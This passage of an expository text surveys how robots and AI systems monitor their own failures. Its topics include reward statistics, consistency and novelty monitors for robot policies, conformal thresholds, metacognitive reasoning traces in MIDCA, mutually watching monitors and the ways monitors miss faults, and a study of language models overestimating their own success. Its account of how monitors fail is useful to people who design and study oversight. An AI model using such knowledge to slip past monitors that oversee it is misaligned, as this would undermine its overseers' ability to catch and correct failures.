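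The average reward per step has no such gap between normal and abnormal values. Suppose the program calculates this average over the last 200 steps, the window the experimenters used to plot performance. The program should collect about 29 rewards in that time, but the number varies because its starting distance from the corner varies. Even if it always takes the shortest route, the average will be below the 85% limit about 4% of the time. A lower limit would prevent most of these false alarms, but the program would then have to do badly for longer before the average fell below it.

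The average reward also depends on the size of the available rewards, not just on the program's behaviour. If the rewards fall from 35 and 15 to 25 and 5, the best possible average drops by more than a third, although the program should still go to the same corner from most squares. The time between rewards stays about the same, which is appropriate because the program has little to relearn.

The time between rewards is a good signal that the program is stuck, but a poor signal that it is heading for the wrong place. If rewards of 25 and 5 are swapped, the program will at first keep going to the corner that now gives 5, and the time between rewards will stay as expected. Comparing each reward with its expected size reveals the change on the first visit.

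The evidence for preferring the time between rewards is weak. Anderson and Perlis state the finding in one sentence without figures, the 2006 paper doesn't repeat it, and none of the versions in the table monitored this quantity on its own. The grid also suits this measure, because rewards arrive often and at fairly regular intervals. If they arrived at random at a constant average rate, about 5% of normal gaps would be more than three times the average. Anderson and colleagues argue that choosing such a simple world made their task harder, since a learner should recover from changes more easily there. That is a reason to expect monitoring to matter in more complex worlds, but it doesn't show which quantity to monitor in them. A designer can still use the method of recording how much each candidate quantity varies when all is well and preferring the one that a failure would push furthest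 outside its normal range.

### Erratic and steady failures

Robots that learn from demonstrations usually receive no rewards, so their designers need other quantities to monitor. Many of these robots also stop learning once they are in use. Anderson and colleagues considered monitoring especially important for such systems, because a fixed policy doesn't correct itself, and a change in the world will keep reducing its performance until something intervenes.

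*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, an early monitor of this kind for diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise step by step. Such a policy predicts a sequence of future actions, carries out only the first few, and then predicts again. Successive predictions therefore overlap, and in normal operation they should agree. If the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right, it may well hit the obstacle.

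Two single predictions can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws many samples each time and measures the distance between the two distributions. It adds up these distances over the whole run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Like CUSUM, this can detect a small problem that persists. But the total only grows, so a long run gets closer to the threshold even if nothing is wrong.

The vehicle at the fence would have passed a consistency check, because it kept choosing "forward". Agia and colleagues call such cases task progression failures and detect them with a second monitor, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and outputs text). It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, the model used in most tests, took 14 seconds on average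 to respond. They accept this delay because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one. When the model received only a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

The table shows how the monitors did in two tests. In the first, two simulated robots tried to close a box and mostly failed erratically. In the second, a real robot pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

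| Monitor | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of actions | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Progress on video | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both together | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

In other simulated tests, where most failures were steady, the consistency check detected only 44% of them. The two monitors together detected 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. This fits the grid result, in which no single quantity revealed every kind of failure. The models in these tests are now old, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) still separates erratic failures from failures to progress, and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) explores ways to monitor progress with less computation.

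### A threshold from successful runs

Most scores for learned policies, including consistency scores, have no natural limit, and the noise rarely follows a known distribution, so the designer can't look up a threshold as they could for a Kalman filter. The usual solution is conformal calibration, which computes the threshold from a set of successful runs.

Suppose a robot has completed a task nine times, and the highest score in each run was 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.8 and 4.4. The designer sets the threshold at 4.4. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the highest score, whatever the distribution of scores. The new run therefore has a one in ten chance of exceeding 4.4 and causing a false alarm.

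With n successful runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues had only ten for calibration in the chair test, so even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees a false-alarm rate no better than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The calculation uses the highest score from each run, so its 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole run and already accounts for the monitor's repeated checks. The 5% test on a speed sensor produced 1,800 false alarms an hour because the rate applied to every reading.

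Many monitors refine this with a threshold that changes during the run. If a robot's score always rises when it grasps an object, a constant threshold high enough to allow for that would miss smaller rises at moments when the score is usually lower. The designer therefore divides the successful runs into two groups and uses the first to compute the average score at each moment and, in some versions, its usual spread. For each run in the second group, the designer finds the largest excess over that average, then calibrates the threshold on these excesses, as in the example.

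The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detection would require failed runs as well. Using two monitors weakens the false-alarm guarantee. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rate for the pair can be as high as 10%.

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how often the policy fails, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor detects 60% of the failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will raise 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 57% of its alarms will be right. If the policy improves until only 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the monitor will raise 6 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, and only about 11% will be right. Under the condition D × V > F × I, the same monitor could be worth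 having before the improvement but not after it.

### The crumpled towel

Conformal calibration assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the ten runs in the example were shuffled, nobody should be able to tell which was new. This assumption fails when conditions shift. Suppose the lighting changes and adds 1.5 to every score without affecting the task. The nine successful runs would then have scored between 3.6 and 5.9, and five of them would have exceeded the threshold of 4.4. The false-alarm rate would be over 50% instead of the calculated 10%.

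Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, observed this on real robots. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns what successful runs look like and gives a high score to anything unfamiliar. It needs no examples of failure, which helps because a robot can fail in many ways. In one simple task, putting a square nut on a peg, the nut slipped out early or late, ended up tilted, or never left the table.

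In simulation, the monitor's alarm thresholds from normal conditions still worked after the experimenters raised a camera by ten centimetres mid-run. With thresholds from flat towels, most versions of the monitor did worse when two robot arms had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. Some versions raised an alarm in nearly every run, although the policy succeeded in more than half of them.

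Xu and colleagues suggest that the alarms weren't entirely wrong. Many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and could arguably count as failures, depending on which standard the designer cares about. Such runs meet the goal but don't match the record of normal behaviour, and FAIL-Detect checks only against that record. The monitors worked better after calibration on successful runs from the new conditions, but designers can do this only for conditions they have foreseen.

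FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. For example, a monitor that raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs would reach 76% by detecting 57% of failures. The reported figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the results of the best-performing detection score for each task, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

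Xu and colleagues also tested Sentinel's consistency check without the vision-language model. In nearly all their simulated tests, it raised alarms after an average successful run would have finished. It took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own preferred score.

### Signals inside the policy

Novelty is an especially poor sign of failure in a policy meant for new tasks, such as a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks in their training data and 30–60% of attempts at tasks outside it. A monitor that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would interrupt many successful runs.

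*SAFE* looks for signs of failure in the model's internal features, a long list of numbers in its last layer before it outputs an action. When the experimenters plotted these features for one model, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region. In one run, the features moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

The monitor is a small neural network that learns from successful and failed runs to turn these features into a score. In one version, it adds a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total can exceed 1 and isn't a probability of failure. Training requires only one label for each run, not the moment it went wrong. The threshold comes from successful runs, as in FAIL-Detect.

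The table compares three signals on simulated tasks that the monitors had not seen in training. Each figure is the percentage chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so random scoring would give 50. This measure covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show the detection or false-alarm rate at any particular one.

| Signal | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST | π₀ | π₀, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
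| Consistency (Sentinel's check) | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| Novelty (FAIL-Detect's score) | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| Internal features (*SAFE*) | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

The consistency check was the best of the three signals for one model and no better than chance for another. It can't be used on OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time and so has no overlapping predictions to compare. Internal features were the most reliable signal, but on π₀ in the first simulator they did about as well as novelty, which needs no failed runs. Designers should therefore test several signals on their policy before choosing one.

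The threshold is a weaker point because *SAFE* calibrates it on familiar tasks and then uses it on unfamiliar ones. The runs therefore aren't exchangeable, and the guarantee doesn't strictly hold where the monitor is most needed. *FailureSpot* (2026) also takes its thresholds from familiar tasks, though it tries to determine more precisely when a failure begins. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses shifted conditions directly. It keeps *SAFE*'s approach but trains and calibrates with contrast sets, usually pairs of slightly different examples with different outcomes. This should help with shifts that resemble the pairs, but a new kind of shift could still invalidate the threshold.

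Detecting a failure is also easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses internal features to classify the failure after the first alarm. On a real robot with five possible types, one version was right 57% of the time on familiar tasks but only 16% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 20%. Another version was right 54% and 22% of the time, respectively. On an unfamiliar task, an alarm from such a monitor is therefore a reason for the robot to stop or ask for help, but the diagnosis is too unreliable to use for choosing a repair.

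## Expectations about the system's own reasoning

A planning program works in separate steps, such as choosing a goal, making a plan and explaining a surprise, so its designer can state what each step should produce. These expectations are useful because reasoning can fail even when every sensor is accurate and every action has its normal effect. A learned policy, by contrast, gives a monitor little to check between observation and action except long lists of numbers.

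Suppose the parcel robot also has to water the office plants. Its planner might run out of memory and return no plan. The robot might keep switching between two routes, turning round each time, or never water the plants because a new delivery always comes first. Its knowledge base might also become too large to search in time. If a search compares a question with every stored belief, and each comparison takes 10 microseconds, the search takes 10 milliseconds with 1,000 beliefs and one second with 100,000. The answers would still be correct, but too late for a robot that has to avoid a trolley. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) adds the case of reasoning that concentrates on irrelevant details, perhaps because several goals compete.

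### A record of mental states

To check its reasoning, a system needs a record of it, which researchers call a trace. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. A MIDCA agent runs one cycle that acts on the world and a second that monitors and changes the first. The first cycle has six phases, in which the agent perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, evaluates whether it has reached its goal, commits to a goal, plans, and acts.

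The trace lists mental states and mental actions in turn:

s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ

"Mental" only means that the states and actions are inside the program. A mental state has seven entries: the current goal, the agenda of all goals, the current plan, the current model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations, and the last action in the world. A mental action reads or changes these entries. MIDCA has eight mental actions, because it divides interpretation into detecting discrepancies, explaining them and adding new goals.

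A metacognitive expectation is a triple (s, a, s′). It states that if the mental state s meets certain conditions and the program carries out the mental action a, the next state s′ should meet certain other conditions. Dannenhauer, Cox and Muñoz-Avila defined it in 2018 as a function that takes such a triple and returns true or false, but Cox and colleagues treat the difference as unimportant. Their simplest example concerns planning:

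(there is a current goal in s, Plan, there is a plan in s′)

If the planner finishes without producing a plan, the expectation fails, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the world.

This expectation doesn't specify which plan should appear, because the monitor would have to do the planning itself to predict that. The check therefore takes very little computation, but it will pass a plan that sends the robot to the wrong desk. The designer also has to distinguish a missing plan from an empty one, which is the correct result if the goal is already true.

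### Failures that no single step shows

A triple covers one step of reasoning, but several of the parcel robot's problems take more than one step to appear. The expectations and limits below are illustrations.

| Failure | Expectation that would expose it | Is one step of the trace enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner returns no plan | After planning for a goal, there is a plan | Yes |
| The robot never waters the plants | Every goal on the agenda becomes the current goal within 50 cycles | No. Each step correctly selects a goal, but always a different one. |
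| The robot keeps switching between two routes | The same goal, world state and plan don't recur together | No. The monitor has to compare the latest state with earlier ones. |
| Searching the knowledge base takes too long | Every search ends within 0.2 seconds | No. There is no next state to check until the search ends. |

The check for loops can raise false alarms because a trace rarely contains the program's complete state. If the complete state recurs, a program that always does the same thing in the same state will repeat itself until something outside changes. But when the robot is waiting for a lift, the seven entries in the trace may stay the same while a counter elsewhere in its memory approaches the value at which it will take the stairs.

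MIDCA runs its monitoring cycle at the end of each phase of the first cycle, so the slow search raises the same problem as an action that never ends. Cox and colleagues call this monitoring explanatory, because it works in hindsight, and leave controlling reasoning still in progress to future research. Kennedy argues that monitoring has to run at the same time as the reasoning it checks, since a failed component may never hand over control. Given the comparison times above, a limit of 0.2 seconds would also give an early warning, because the search would exceed it at 20,000 beliefs, long before it took one second.

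### Herbicide on the wrong plant

The main example in *Computational Metacognition* is an agent that looks after a garden. Its goals are to remove invasive plants and preserve native ones. It doesn't have the information that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. In one small problem, there is an invasive plant at position (3,2) and a native one next to it at (3,3). If we leave out the movements and the steps that change nothing important, the trace looks roughly like this:

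| Mental action | Relevant entry in the next mental state |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan: spray (3,2) |
| Act | Last action: spray |
| Perceive | World: no native plant at (3,3) |
| Detect discrepancies | Discrepancy: the native plant should still be there |
| Explain | No explanation |

The dead plant is an ordinary anomaly because it concerns the world. The last row shows a violation of the metacognitive expectation that the "Explain" step will produce an explanation after a discrepancy.

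The monitoring cycle then looks for the cause in a library of stored patterns. One pattern applies when a native plant has died and the agent can't explain why. According to this pattern, the cause is that the agent sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and the agent's description of spraying is incomplete. The agent can correct the last of these conditions, so the cycle sets a goal of learning a better description. A standard planner produces a one-step plan that runs a learning program called FOIL. From examples of failed plans, FOIL might learn that spraying a square also affects the square directly to the north. MIDCA adds this effect to the agent's action model, and future plans take it into account.

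The agent relies heavily on the stored pattern. Somebody had to foresee that an unexplained death after spraying could mean that the description of spraying is incomplete, but the agent works out for itself which squares the herbicide affects.

Any explanation, even a false one, also satisfies the expectation. Cox and colleagues note that if the agent had observed another gardener spraying the native plant, it could have explained the death, and the metacognitive expectation would have held. But if the agent and the gardener had sprayed at the same time, the agent would attribute the death to the gardener and keep its faulty action model. It could detect the error only by keeping count of its explanations and noticing that plants die next to sprayed squares whether or not anyone else is there.

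MIDCA can respond to a failure in reasoning in three ways. It can learn, change the agent's goals, or change the agent's method of reasoning. Dannenhauer's *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* reports preliminary results from an agent that used a trace to replace its planner with another one. Replacing the planner is suitable when it returns no plan, provided the second planner doesn't have the same limitation.

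### What the garden experiments tested

Cox and colleagues compared this learning agent with a standard planning agent that sprayed every invasive plant and never learned. Both worked on a ten-by-ten grid, with the plants placed at random in a six-by-six garden. The number of goals ranged from 1 to 20, with 100 random problems for each number, so each experiment had 2,000 trials. The ratio of native to invasive plants was 75:25 in the first experiment and 60:40 in the second.

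The learning agent achieved more goals than the standard agent in both experiments, though both achieved a smaller share of their goals as the number of goals rose. With 20 goals in the first experiment, the learning agent's median was well above the standard agent's, and its results varied much less. The paper gives the scores only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. Even an agent with a perfect action model would fail some goals. In the small problem above, for example, the invasive plant is at the edge of the garden, and the agent can't kill it without also killing the native plant.

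The advantage was smaller in the second experiment. Cox and colleagues attribute this to fewer native plants growing next to invasive ones, but with random placement, such neighbours should have been more common. Twenty plants in a ratio of 75:25 are 15 native and 5 invasive, which makes 75 possible native-invasive pairs. In a ratio of 60:40, they are 12 and 8, which makes 96 pairs.

A more likely reason is that the learning agent can reject harmful goals. If each plant counts as one goal, as in the small problem, an agent that never sprayed would achieve 75% of its goals in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Spraying less therefore helps less when more of the plants are invasive. A comparison with this inactive agent would have shown how much of the learning agent's advantage came from spraying less and how much from spraying better.

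The experiments also don't isolate the effect of monitoring the reasoning. The standard agent lacked both monitoring and learning, so the results show that a better description of spraying helps, but not that an agent must notice a failed explanation to get one. A simpler agent could run FOIL after every unexpected death and might do equally well. Cox and colleagues see a problem with comparing their agent to one that learns without metacognition, because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive in itself. That is a reasonable definition, but a designer still needs to find out whether the second cycle is worth building. It would be most clearly useful in a garden where many plants die for other reasons, because an agent that ran FOIL after every death would learn from misleading examples.

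### Thirty-six architectures and no common test

MIDCA is one of many systems that record their own reasoning. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic literature search that found 36 architectures that store such records and use them. The review counted only systems that keep a history, so it excluded those with only a model of their present state or a feeling of confidence with no record of when it occurred. The records range from lists of symbolic events, as in MIDCA, to numerical measures of arousal.

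Systems use these records as training data and to set new learning goals, save computation on familiar problems, escape from loops, and find which decision caused a success or failure. A record also shows which decisions depend on which facts. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a household robot plans to dry the washing outdoors because the forecast is sunny. If the forecast changes, the robot can look up which decisions used it and revise only those.

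The review found that the field lacks shared standards and benchmarks, and that many research groups took their ideas directly from human psychology instead of earlier architectures, so they repeatedly invented the same things. The systems record different data at different levels of detail and use different terms for them. A good result in one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another, and a designer can't look up which kind of trace exposes the most failures for the least computation. A useful benchmark would insert the same faults, such as a planner that returns nothing or a goal that never becomes current, into several architectures. It would then measure how many faults each architecture detects, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

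Many newer systems monitor their reasoning even less. Oh and Gobet (2025) point out in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that language models that generate an answer and then verify it do so without the monitoring that would determine when and how to start reasoning.

### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor is also a program, so it can fail. It may stop running or work from a wrong description of the reasoning it checks. A second monitor could check the first, but the second would need a third, and so on. Designers have at least three ways to end this regress.

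Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop (MCL) monitors its own repairs and treats too much time without progress as an anomaly. This keeps a failing repair from continuing indefinitely, even if the system hasn't diagnosed what is wrong with it. For example, a system with four possible repairs and a limit of 30 seconds for each will have tried them all after two minutes, and can then ask for help or give up.

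A time limit on repairs doesn't detect a bad repair that finishes on time, such as discarding a good policy. A limit that is too short also stops repairs that would have worked. On the grid with two rewards, the learners that explored steadily did badly at first and overtook plain Q-learning only later, so their repair would have looked like a failure in an early check. If the loop itself has stopped running, it can't enforce the limit.

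Kennedy proposes replacing the hierarchy of monitors with two monitors that watch each other as well as the component that reasons about the task, so that all three are observed.

The monitors learn to recognize normal operation during two training phases. In the first, both observe the task component in a protected environment. In the second, the experimenters attack only the task component. The monitors take turns repairing it, and while one makes repairs, the other records how a working monitor behaves. After training, any part may come under attack. The method assumes that a monitor behaves much the same when repairing another monitor as when repairing the task component. Kennedy considers this reasonable if the monitors use the same code for both jobs.

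Kennedy tested the idea in a simulated world where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the system "dies" if the total falls too low. The program consists of rules, and its trace lists the rules that have recently fired. The experimenters inserted faults into the monitors and into the vehicle's perception, for example making it miss a nearby ditch. When a monitor detected a faulty component, it replaced that component with a trusted backup. Kennedy reports that this worked, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The repairs also depended on backups that the faults had not affected.

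A monitor in this prototype diagnosed a failure only if the pattern of rules was unusual and conditions in the world had also worsened unexpectedly. This prevented alarms about harmless unusual reasoning, but the monitor couldn't respond to faulty reasoning until the damage had begun, which would be too late if the system were at the edge of a ditch.

Two monitors may also disagree. One may report an error in the task component while the other reports that the first monitor is wrong, and the reports alone don't show which is right. Kennedy therefore also tried three monitors that decide by majority vote. This worked in her restricted world, but the monitors had to learn the voting procedure as part of each other's normal behaviour, which she expects to be a significant challenge in large systems.

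Monitors that share a wrong assumption are a more serious problem. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 1% of failures will go undetected. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared assumption, about 5.3% will. Kennedy notes that a monitor has no grounds for questioning another that uses the same knowledge and methods. She suggests that one monitor could examine the pattern of rules and the other how the contents of memory change. This conflicts with reusing the same code, which makes the monitors easier to learn about but more likely to fail together.

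The regress can also end with a monitor so small that engineers can check it completely before the system runs. Cassini's command-loss timer is nearly that simple. A timer that counts from 100 to zero, and at each step either receives a reset signal or doesn't, has only 202 cases, and a program can test every one. Nobody could test every case of MIDCA's second cycle, which contains a library of explanations, a planner and a learning program.

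Verification shows that the timer follows its rule, but not that the rule is good. A common mistake is to reset the timer whenever the program is active. The robot that keeps switching between two routes is always active, so it would never trigger the alarm. The timer should reset only on evidence of progress, such as the robot completing a step of its plan for the first time. The timer also needs its own clock and power supply, since it would otherwise stop when the computer it monitors stops.

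A watchdog timer can detect very little, so it can't replace a monitor that examines the system's reasoning trace, but it is well suited to checking whether that monitor is still running. If the monitor fails to complete a test case by its deadline, the timer can restart it or put the system into a safe state. A test case should contain a known fault, because a broken monitor that always reports "no anomaly" would pass a test without one. This arrangement still misses faults that neither the monitor nor the test cases cover.

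### When monitoring does more harm than good

Kennedy distinguishes two costs of monitoring. It takes processing time, and its mistaken interventions, such as making the system learn something irrelevant, can interfere with the task. The condition that Anderson and colleagues proposed for MCL, D × V > F × I, includes only the second cost. With the first added, it becomes

D × V > F × I + C

where C is the cost of running the checks over the same period. Suppose that in one day a monitor detects two real problems and saves ten minutes each time. It also raises five false alarms that waste two minutes each. Without C, the monitor gains ten minutes a day. But if the checks slow the robot down by 15 minutes a day in total, the robot would do better without them.

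The trace also takes up memory. If a robot records ten mental states a second and each needs two kilobytes, it will store about 1.7 gigabytes a day. Searching such a record can become the kind of slow search the monitor is supposed to detect.

Cox and colleagues concede that under severe time pressure, reasoning about reasoning may waste computation the agent needs to solve the problem or act. They add that metacognition doesn't always benefit people either, citing Wilson and Schooler (1991) and Norman (2020). Findings about people don't transfer directly to programs, which can check a trace without disturbing the reasoning it records. For programs, the harm comes mainly from how they respond to what they find. On the grid with two rewards, for example, steady exploration did worse on average than Q-learning without a monitor.

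One way to reduce the computation needed for monitoring is to run a simple check all the time and a more demanding one only when the simple check finds something. Krause, Schermerhorn and Scheutz tried this in *Crossing Boundaries* with a robot that had to find the door of a research lab in a corridor. Three doors had signs in the same shade of blue, and the lab was the third. The robot could use a fast detector that looked for blue areas or a slower one that compared detailed image features.

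With only the fast detector, the robot used little processing power but stopped at the first door. With only the slow one, it used much more and drove past the lab, because the sign wasn't in view long enough. In the third set-up, the vision component switched to the fast detector after ten seconds without a match. When the fast detector found something blue, the component switched back to the slow one and sent a request to the robot's goal manager to pause the robot. The robot correctly rejected the first two doors. The demonstration covers a single corridor, and the designers already knew that the fast detector would rarely miss the right sign. If a check that uses little processing power misses many failures, the more demanding check won't run for those failures.

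The request to pause also shows why different levels of a system need to share the results of their checks. The vision component could detect that it needed more time, but it couldn't stop the robot. Krause and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that has to drive somewhere and take a photograph. If only the part that follows the plan monitors itself, the robot won't detect a broken camera until it arrives. A camera component that can report the fault allows the robot to respond before it sets out.

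The same method works for traces. A clock and a check that each step has produced something can run all the time, and Kennedy suggests that a monitor could record more detail once it has detected an anomaly. But the cause often lies in the steps just before the anomaly, which the monitor recorded in less detail. A system can avoid this by always recording the full trace and overwriting anything more than a few minutes old, unless an anomaly occurs.

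## Estimates of the system's own chance of success

A competence estimate is a system's own estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. For example, a robot that finds out before a trip that its camera is broken can put its chance of bringing back a photograph near zero. The estimate helps the system decide whether to start a task, whether to continue it, and afterwards whether to hand over the result or check it again.

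### A robot's forecast from its own record

Roboticists call this ability proficiency self-assessment. A robot that has a plan can estimate its chance of success from its record of each action. Suppose the parcel robot's past success rate is 97% for picking up a parcel, 99% for passing the door, 95% for driving to the desk and 98% for putting the parcel down. If failures are independent and the robot gets one attempt at each action, its chance of delivering the next parcel is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 89%. Once it has passed the door with the parcel, only the last two factors remain, and the estimate rises to 93%.

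After putting the parcel down, the robot can look at the desk. Suppose its camera detects a parcel there after 99% of successful deliveries but also after 10% of failed ones, because people leave other parcels on the desk. If the robot has no other evidence about how the last two actions went, the estimate rises from 93% to 99% when the camera detects a parcel and falls to about 13% when it doesn't. This final estimate is much more informative than the first because it uses an observation of the result.

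The accuracy of the first estimate depends on how well the record matches current conditions. If the robot collected its driving figures in a quiet corridor, they will be too high on a day when people are moving furniture, so it also has to check whether the assumptions behind the figures still hold. A learned policy has no separate actions to record, so designers can use only its success rate on whole tasks. That rate can be far lower on unfamiliar tasks, as it was for the vision-language-action models in *SAFE*.

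### Right on average, or right about which

Competence estimates can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match observed success rates, so that about 70% of the tasks with an estimate of 70% succeed. They discriminate if tasks that succeed get higher estimates than tasks that fail. Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how large language models (LLMs) assess themselves.

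Suppose two robots each make a forecast for the same ten tasks, and both succeed at the same six.

| | Forecast for the six successes | Forecast for the four failures | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 60% |
| Robot B | 95% each | 85% each | 91% | 60% |

Robot A's estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish between tasks. Robot B's estimates perfectly separate successes from failures but are badly overconfident.

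The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Robot A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and robot B scores 1. If robot B had given one of its failures 99%, it would have ranked 18 of the 24 pairs correctly and scored 0.75.

To measure calibration, researchers often group similar forecasts and average the gaps between forecast and success rate. This average is called the expected calibration error. Robot B's forecasts are 5 points too low for the six successes and 85 points too high for the four failures, so its expected calibration error is 37 points, or 0.37. Its overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate, is only 31 points because the forecasts that were too low partly offset those that were too high.

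An engineer with a long enough record of robot B's forecasts could correct them by replacing 95% with nearly 100% and 85% with nearly zero. No such correction would help robot A, because it gives every task the same number.

### Attempt, decline or ask

Suppose a success gains G, a failure loses L, and declining the task gains and loses nothing. A system with a probability p of success can expect pG − (1 − p)L from an attempt, which is positive only if

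p > L / (G + L)

If a successful delivery is worth €4 and a failed one costs €16 because somebody has to search for the parcel, the parcel robot should attempt only deliveries with a chance of success above 16/20, or 80%.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance of success for a delivery when its true chance is 70%. It calculates an expected gain of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = €2, so it accepts. On average it will lose €2, because 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 16 = −2. Overconfidence is harmless if the estimate and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold. For example, a robot that estimates 99% when its true chance is 90% is still right to accept.

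With the same gains and losses, robot A in the table would decline all ten tasks and earn nothing. Robot B would accept all ten, gain €24 from its successes and lose €64 from its failures. It could use its forecasts to earn the full €24 without the losses, but only after somebody had corrected their scale.

Asking for help adds a third option. If a person can guarantee success at a cost of C, asking earns G − C. The robot should then act alone only if

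p > 1 − C / (G + L)

If help costs €3, this threshold is 85%. Below it the robot should ask, since asking earns €1 and declining earns nothing. But the robot that estimates its chance at 90% won't ask, although its true chance is only 70%. Overconfidence therefore also keeps a system from asking for help it needs. If help costs more than the €4 that a delivery is worth, asking loses money, so the robot should attempt the delivery if its chance of success is above 80% and decline otherwise.

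### Nine contracts for a language model

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether language models can forecast their own chance of success and use those forecasts. They ran three experiments with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt, then attempted them separately. The prompt warned that failing a task the model had predicted it could solve would be a very serious mistake. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because those models could otherwise solve the task before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though the paper shows by how much only in charts. The overestimate shrank with each more capable Claude model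 but showed no trend across GPT or Llama models. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models tended to be better at this, but most of them did worse than several GPT and Llama models.

In the second experiment, a model had to accept or decline nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it gained $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, so accepting was worthwhile only when its chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of the two kinds. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract. Earlier offers, code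 and results stayed in the model's input, so it could learn from them.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate, and its profit stayed close to zero. Profits also rose greatly for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. At the end of the series, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, although it had been able to do only half the tasks.

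The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They had barely improved at telling soluble tasks from insoluble ones. For example, a model that accepts 70% of the soluble tasks and 30% of the insoluble ones earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, or 20 cents per contract offered. If it made the same forecasts but lowered its threshold enough to accept everything, it would earn nothing.

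Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from this. First, the prompt instructed the models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful, so it is unclear whether they would have learned from failure without this instruction. Second, the original models had all solved the same tasks and failed the same others, so a model could have told the two groups apart by general difficulty alone, without any information about its own abilities.

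Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions fitted the forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit w, they looked for the threshold p that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A model exactly at its threshold should be indifferent between the two choices, which gives an equation for the value u that it places on money:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only contracts it rates above 80%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models applied a threshold quite consistently, and all were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide more or less rationally, but from forecasts that are too high.

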